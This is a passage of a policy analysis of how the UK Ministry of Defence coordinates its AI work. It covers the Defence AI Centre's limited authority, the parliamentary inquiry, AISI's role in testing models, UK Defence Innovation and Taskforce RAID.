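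The government had described the partnership as a way to assess risks, not to approve models for military use, and there is no public evidence that AISI has approved any. But Khlaaf makes a good point about independence. The announcement of AISI's new name also included an agreement between the government and Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests. A different team, the Sovereign AI unit, negotiated the agreement, but the government was still seeking business from a company it was also supposed to scrutinise.

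AISI also needs the companies' cooperation, because it has no legal power to make them hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days. A British command waiting for AISI's results would have had to wait longer or go ahead without them.

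The armed forces' AI may soon need frequent retesting. In December 2026 the government awarded £3.1 million to Arondite, a British company whose software the Royal Navy and 16 Air Assault Brigade already use to run missions. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the contract will let defence swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The work supports Taskforce RAID, which the MOD created in June 2026 to speed up the delivery of AI. Easy swapping protects the forces if a supplier fails or a foreign government cuts off access. However, a new model can make different mistakes from the old one, so somebody would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each change.

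No public rule clearly makes a single body responsible for testing a model that the Navy might use to summarise reports during an operation. Under JSP 936, the responsibility would fall mainly on the organisation using the model. AISI might already have tested the model for dangerous abilities, but those tests would not show whether it can summarise reports accurately in those conditions. Dstl has the scientists and the military knowledge to test that. The DAIC could share the results so that three commands don't pay for the same test, but no public rule requires AISI, Dstl and the DAIC to work together in this way.

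Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that check AI in the most sensitive uses, particularly in critical national infrastructure. The national accreditation service would certify the firms that met them. The MOD could probably use a similar scheme for commercial models. But AISI's current remit is security research, and ministers would have to widen it. For now, the command that wants to use a commercial model is the most likely to assess it, with whatever help it can get from Dstl.

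## Who had the authority to coordinate

The MOD wanted the DAIC to stop the Army, Royal Navy and Royal Air Force from separately solving the same AI problems. The centre could advise them and offer them shared tools, but it appears to have had little or no authority to give them orders.

### RUSI's early warning

Soon after Boris Johnson announced the centre in November 2020, Trevor Taylor, a researcher at the defence think tank RUSI, called it "a vision, in search of a role" in *Unpacking the UK’s Newly Announced Centre on Artificial Intelligence*. He listed seven defence bodies that were already dealing with AI, and thought the new centre would have to complement them. Dstl had its AI Laboratory, Defence Digital had an AI centre of expertise, and Strategic Command had an innovation team called jHub. The three services and the MOD's doctrine centre each had a unit with an interest in AI.

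Taylor also pointed out that the individual services, rather than any body above them, led decisions on how to spend defence money. The people holding those budgets might not understand what AI offered. For example, the new centre could show the Navy a very good way to predict engine failures, and the Navy could still spend the money on something else.

Taylor suggested five jobs for the centre, mostly modelled on an American equivalent set up in 2018. The centre could educate people about AI, promote better data, provide shared tools, look after computing infrastructure and lead the debate on ethics. When the MOD divided up the work in 2022, it gave ethics policy to the DAU and infrastructure to the chief information officer. The DAIC therefore started with a narrower job than he had suggested, and with as little control over the services' money as he had feared.

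### What the Defence Committee heard

The House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee opened an inquiry into defence AI in December 2023. It received 22 written submissions and held three oral sessions in February and March 2024. The general election that July came before it could report, so the full Defence Committee in the new Parliament used the same evidence to finish the inquiry and published its findings in January 2025.

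The committee concluded that responsibility for AI across defence was "diffuse" and that the MOD's approach was less joined up than it should be. The trade body techUK told the inquiry that the front-line commands had their own AI centres, but it could not tell how these related to the DAIC or whether the DAIC had the authority to mandate anything across the services. James Black of RAND Europe, a research organisation, said the three services sometimes looked at similar problems separately.

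The committee saw the rank of the DAIC's head, a one-star officer (a brigadier, commodore or air commodore), as a sign of the centre's limited influence. The heads of the three services are four-star officers. Mark Francois, a member of the sub-committee, said that changing anything in the MOD takes strong support from ministers or at least a four-star officer. A commodore could still persuade people, but would struggle to overrule an admiral with his own budget and plans.

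Industry witnesses were also unsure where the DAIC was based, or whether it had a physical presence. This matters because they were senior people from defence companies, and talking to industry was one of the centre's main jobs.

Simon Harwood of the defence company Leonardo gave the fullest account of the problem in February 2024, in the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024). His "one big question" was who was in charge, whether one of the services, Strategic Command, special forces or even the science department. Francois suggested the word "atomised" for the MOD's leadership on AI, and Harwood said he liked it. Harwood also asked where the other commands were among the three organisations behind DAIC-X. The criticism is fair, because the MOD had built the centre from the organisations that research, buy and connect technology, and had left out the Army, Navy and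 RAF, which would have to use it.

Companies wanted the DAIC to have more reach, but they still thought well of it. Harwood called it an excellent initiative, a witness from the software company Palantir said it had made significant strides in its first couple of years, and techUK thought it communicated its priorities clearly.

### The ministry's reply

Ministers and officials gave evidence to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee on 19 March 2024 (*Oral evidence*, 2024). Asked who was in charge, James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, named the defence secretary and said that Paul Lincoln, the second permanent secretary, was responsible from day to day. Lincoln then described the structure below him without mentioning the DAIC. The DAU reported to him on policy, Lieutenant General Rob Magowan, a deputy chief of the defence staff, oversaw the organisations that delivered military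 capability, and the chief information officer kept digital work coherent.

John Spellar, another member, said that AI could only be a small part of Lincoln's job and asked who was making sure it got done. Lincoln pointed to his hub-and-spoke model and said that he chaired an AI delivery group and held the commands to account for AI as he would for any other military capability.

The hub-and-spoke model is a reasonable way to run a large department, but the hub had trouble showing results from the spokes. The House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's inquiry found that two and a half years after the 2022 strategy asked every command for a plan, only the Army had published a full AI strategy. The Navy had a "roadmap" that was not public, and it was not clear which other parts of defence had responded. The MOD said that the plans were "maturing rapidly", which may well have been true, but nobody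 outside the department could verify it.

The hub was also late with some of its own work, including cloud computing for information classified as Secret, which the 2022 strategy had promised by the end of that year. The delay gave the commands a good excuse to buy their own cloud and tools, a temptation Tom Copinger-Symes of Strategic Command had described to MPs.

Officials had a partial answer on interoperability. Copinger-Symes said that the MOD had created an Integration Design Authority to make sure that systems from different services would work together, and Harwood had praised its work on standards. So the MOD could create a body to set technical standards across the services, but it gave that job to a part of Strategic Command other than the DAIC.

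### What the committee wanted, and what happened

The committee did not ask for an AI chief. KBR and Frazer-Nash Consultancy, two engineering firms, had proposed a senior, named official to bring the work together. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, thought that a person responsible for AI in the abstract would produce a lot of conferences. He wanted the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, to make the services build towards a common vision. The committee largely agreed with Stringer, and made three main recommendations on who should lead:

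- The Chief of the Defence Staff should lead the transformation of the armed forces, including their use of AI.
- Strategic Command should make sure that AI developed coherently and worked across the services.
- The DAIC should have its own premises, share good practice, and arrange placements between the forces and industry.

These would have made the DAIC more visible, but the committee gave it no authority over the commands and no budget to influence them with. It was to be "a tool for knowledge exchange", which is probably a realistic role for a joint team under a one-star officer.

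The House of Commons Defence Committee published *Government response to Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence* (2025) on 4 April 2025. Four days later, Coaker (2025), a defence minister, wrote in *Defence* that the MOD's efforts on AI were "cohered through" the DAIC, and counted more than 400 AI-related projects and programmes across the department. He described a much larger role for the centre than Lincoln had a year earlier. The DAIC would have found it hard to coordinate so many projects when most of them belonged to others.

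The MOD partly carried out the first recommendation in June 2026, when it created Taskforce RAID, which reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff. This gives him a personal stake in getting AI to the front line, but not sole charge of AI across the department. The taskforce was created 17 months after the committee's report, and there is no evidence that the report led to it.

The committee had asked for Strategic Command's existing integration role to be strengthened so that it would do more to keep AI coherent. Instead, the command lost the DAIC. In July 2025 the MOD renamed the command Cyber and Specialist Operations Command. By later that year the department's digital organisation, including the DAIC, was part of a new group under the National Armaments Director, the official in charge of acquisition, according to the Ministry of Defence (2025).

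There is no public sign that the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (DAIC) ever got its own premises. On its web page, the centre invites people to follow it on LinkedIn or fill in a form. Its plans for a talent-exchange network and for borrowing staff from industry are close to the placements the committee wanted, but the centre already had those plans.

### UK Defence Innovation

The MOD's first attempt at coordination covered innovation in general. On 1 July 2025 it launched UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) with a ringfenced budget of £400 million a year. *Same, Same but Different?* (2025), a RUSI paper by Pia Hüsch and Linus Terhorst, described the hubs, centres and task forces that UKDI was meant to organise, which were scattered across the front-line commands, head office, Dstl, DE&S and other government departments. Some let soldiers talk directly to developers, some helped start-ups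 find investors, and others connected research programmes with companies.

The government called UKDI an "umbrella" for these bodies, a term Hüsch and Terhorst thought left room for interpretation. The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) had the clearest position, as it became an integral part of UKDI. UKDI also brought together the MOD's Defence Innovation Unit, innovation units in the commands and DE&S's Future Capability Innovation team.

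That last team was very probably the DAIC's old partner, the Future Capability Group, under a newer name. The DAIC's web page still uses the older name, and the MOD has not publicly explained what happened to the DE&S staff who worked in the centre. If the two teams are the same, UKDI took over one of the DAIC's three founding partners. It also took over DASA, which had worked closely with the DAIC.

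This did not necessarily hurt the DAIC. Its former partners now belonged to UKDI, which had far more money, and they could still work with the DAIC. But the DAIC would have to compete for their attention with work on every other kind of technology UKDI was funding.

Dstl was less exposed because it kept its own identity and scientists. The National Armaments Director's new group covers acquisition, science, innovation, support and digital work. If the group includes Dstl, as this description suggests, all the organisations that originally supplied the DAIC now come under one senior official. Having an official who can settle their disagreements could be the most useful change for the DAIC, though it attracted less notice than the new organisations did.

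### Taskforce RAID

The second attempt, the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, was specific to AI and had a much more senior sponsor. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton announced it in June 2026 in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*. The Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* records an allocation of £100 million, equal to three months of UKDI's funding.

The taskforce began with four problems: making sense of intelligence, understanding the electromagnetic environment (radio signals, radar and jamming), speeding up military planning, and using drone swarms. It finds an operational problem, tests new technology against it and puts whatever works into use.

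This is very close to what the MOD had designed DAIC-X and DAIC Ops to do between them. The work on swarms also overlaps with the AUKUS trials. The MOD describes the taskforce as a partner of the DAIC, Dstl, UKDI and AISI but has not published how they divide the work. RAID has probably taken over the most urgent front-line projects, leaving the DAIC with more of the shared tools and guidance. Dstl is harder to replace, because a taskforce will still need specialists to test a drone swarm.

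The defence secretary and four other leaders, including Knighton, sent a letter about AI to the whole department on 10 June. In the Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), they promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI", with a detailed plan from each part of defence. They also listed 22 actions, including some on training, careers, data, doctrine and access to frontier AI models from American companies. One action was a "clear pipeline" for making successful local experiments available across defence, another job that sounds a lot like the work of DAIC Ops.

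The letter partly addressed the committee's complaint that nobody at the top was driving AI, but did less about the complaint that the 2022 strategy lacked measurable targets. Only one of the 22 actions had a deadline, which gave staff a year to take up existing training, and none had a named person or team responsible for it. The signatories said they would set out later what they would do and by when.

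According to the letter, the MOD would work with AISI to explore ways to evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". If this happened, AISI would move well beyond its research on dangerous abilities and into the kind of testing that defence users need. The letter did not mention the DAIC or Dstl. That may mean little, since it mentioned few organisations, but Dstl's scientists would be an obvious choice to help with such tests.

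### Whether the DAIC carried on as before

The DAIC survived both reorganisations. In late 2025 it was planning an "AI Model Arena", a project to help defence use the most advanced AI, and hoped to have it running by its industry event in March 2026. In December 2025 the MOD was still buying technical support for the DAIC's programmes.

It may not be quite the same organisation, however. On the page about RAID, the Ministry of Defence calls it the "Defence AI and Autonomy Centre", without explaining the change. The new name combines the centre's with that of the DAU. The two may have merged, since their remits already overlapped, but a name on a web page is weak evidence of that. The centre's own page still had the old name in September 2026. The page also still placed Defence Digital in Strategic Command, which had been renamed more than a year earlier, so it is a poor guide to how the DAIC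 now works.

### A cure or another body?

Before 2025, a small company with software that helps drones fly in formation might have contacted the DAIC, DASA or one of the commands. RUSI's researchers expected UKDI to give such companies a clear point of contact. A year later RAID opened an "Industry Front Door", where companies can submit ideas, while the DAIC kept its form for companies. Such a company now has at least three central places to try, and RAID warns on its page that it may not reply to every submission.

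The MOD says that RAID's front door is for exchanging ideas and implies no commitment to buy anything. That is normal for early talks with industry, but it will not reassure the companies that gave evidence in 2024. Neil Morphett of Lockheed Martin said he saw plenty of experiments and too few signs of how AI would get into service. Keith Dear, who also gave evidence, said that suppliers were producing "PowerPoint deep" pitches while they waited for clearly funded opportunities. £100 million should pay for some real projects, but whether they last will depend on the commands, which will probably have to pay to run the systems for years afterwards.

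There is a good case for some duplication. Hüsch and Terhorst at RUSI argued that independent hubs, though wasteful, can try different ideas with different suppliers, and that too much coordination can commit a whole organisation to one path. If the Army and Navy try rival drone software for six months, the MOD pays twice but learns which one works. The argument is much weaker for data standards or secure cloud, where three incompatible versions are worse than one. The MOD needs a strong centre for this shared infrastructure, but that centre should be fairly relaxed about trials of rival software.

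RAID seems best suited to problems where speed matters and a senior officer can clear obstacles, and less obviously suited to keeping the whole department coherent. It reports to the Chief of the Defence Staff, while the DAIC is part of the National Armaments Director's group, and head office civil servants had traditionally handled AI policy. Each of these lines of authority now has a more powerful person at the top than the DAIC ever had. If those people disagree, for example over whether to fund a swarm or a shared data system, only the defence secretary is still clearly above them all.

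The MOD also has incomplete information about the AI work it is supposed to coordinate. In February 2024 the MP Derek Twigg said a parliamentary answer had shown that the department did not know how much it was spending on AI. A year later the procurement minister, Maria Eagle, said it did not track the split between public and private work on AI projects across defence, according to UK Defence Journal's *Balancing public and private sector roles in defence AI*. In November 2026 Thomas reported, based on a freedom of information request, that the department also had no central tracking for AI in policy documents.

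The last of these matters least, and none of them proves that coordination has failed. The MOD could count 400 projects in 2025, so it had some central overview. But the request became known five months after the department's leaders had urged everyone to use AI and promised to spread the best local experiments across defence. To keep that promise, someone at the centre will have to know what the local experiments are.
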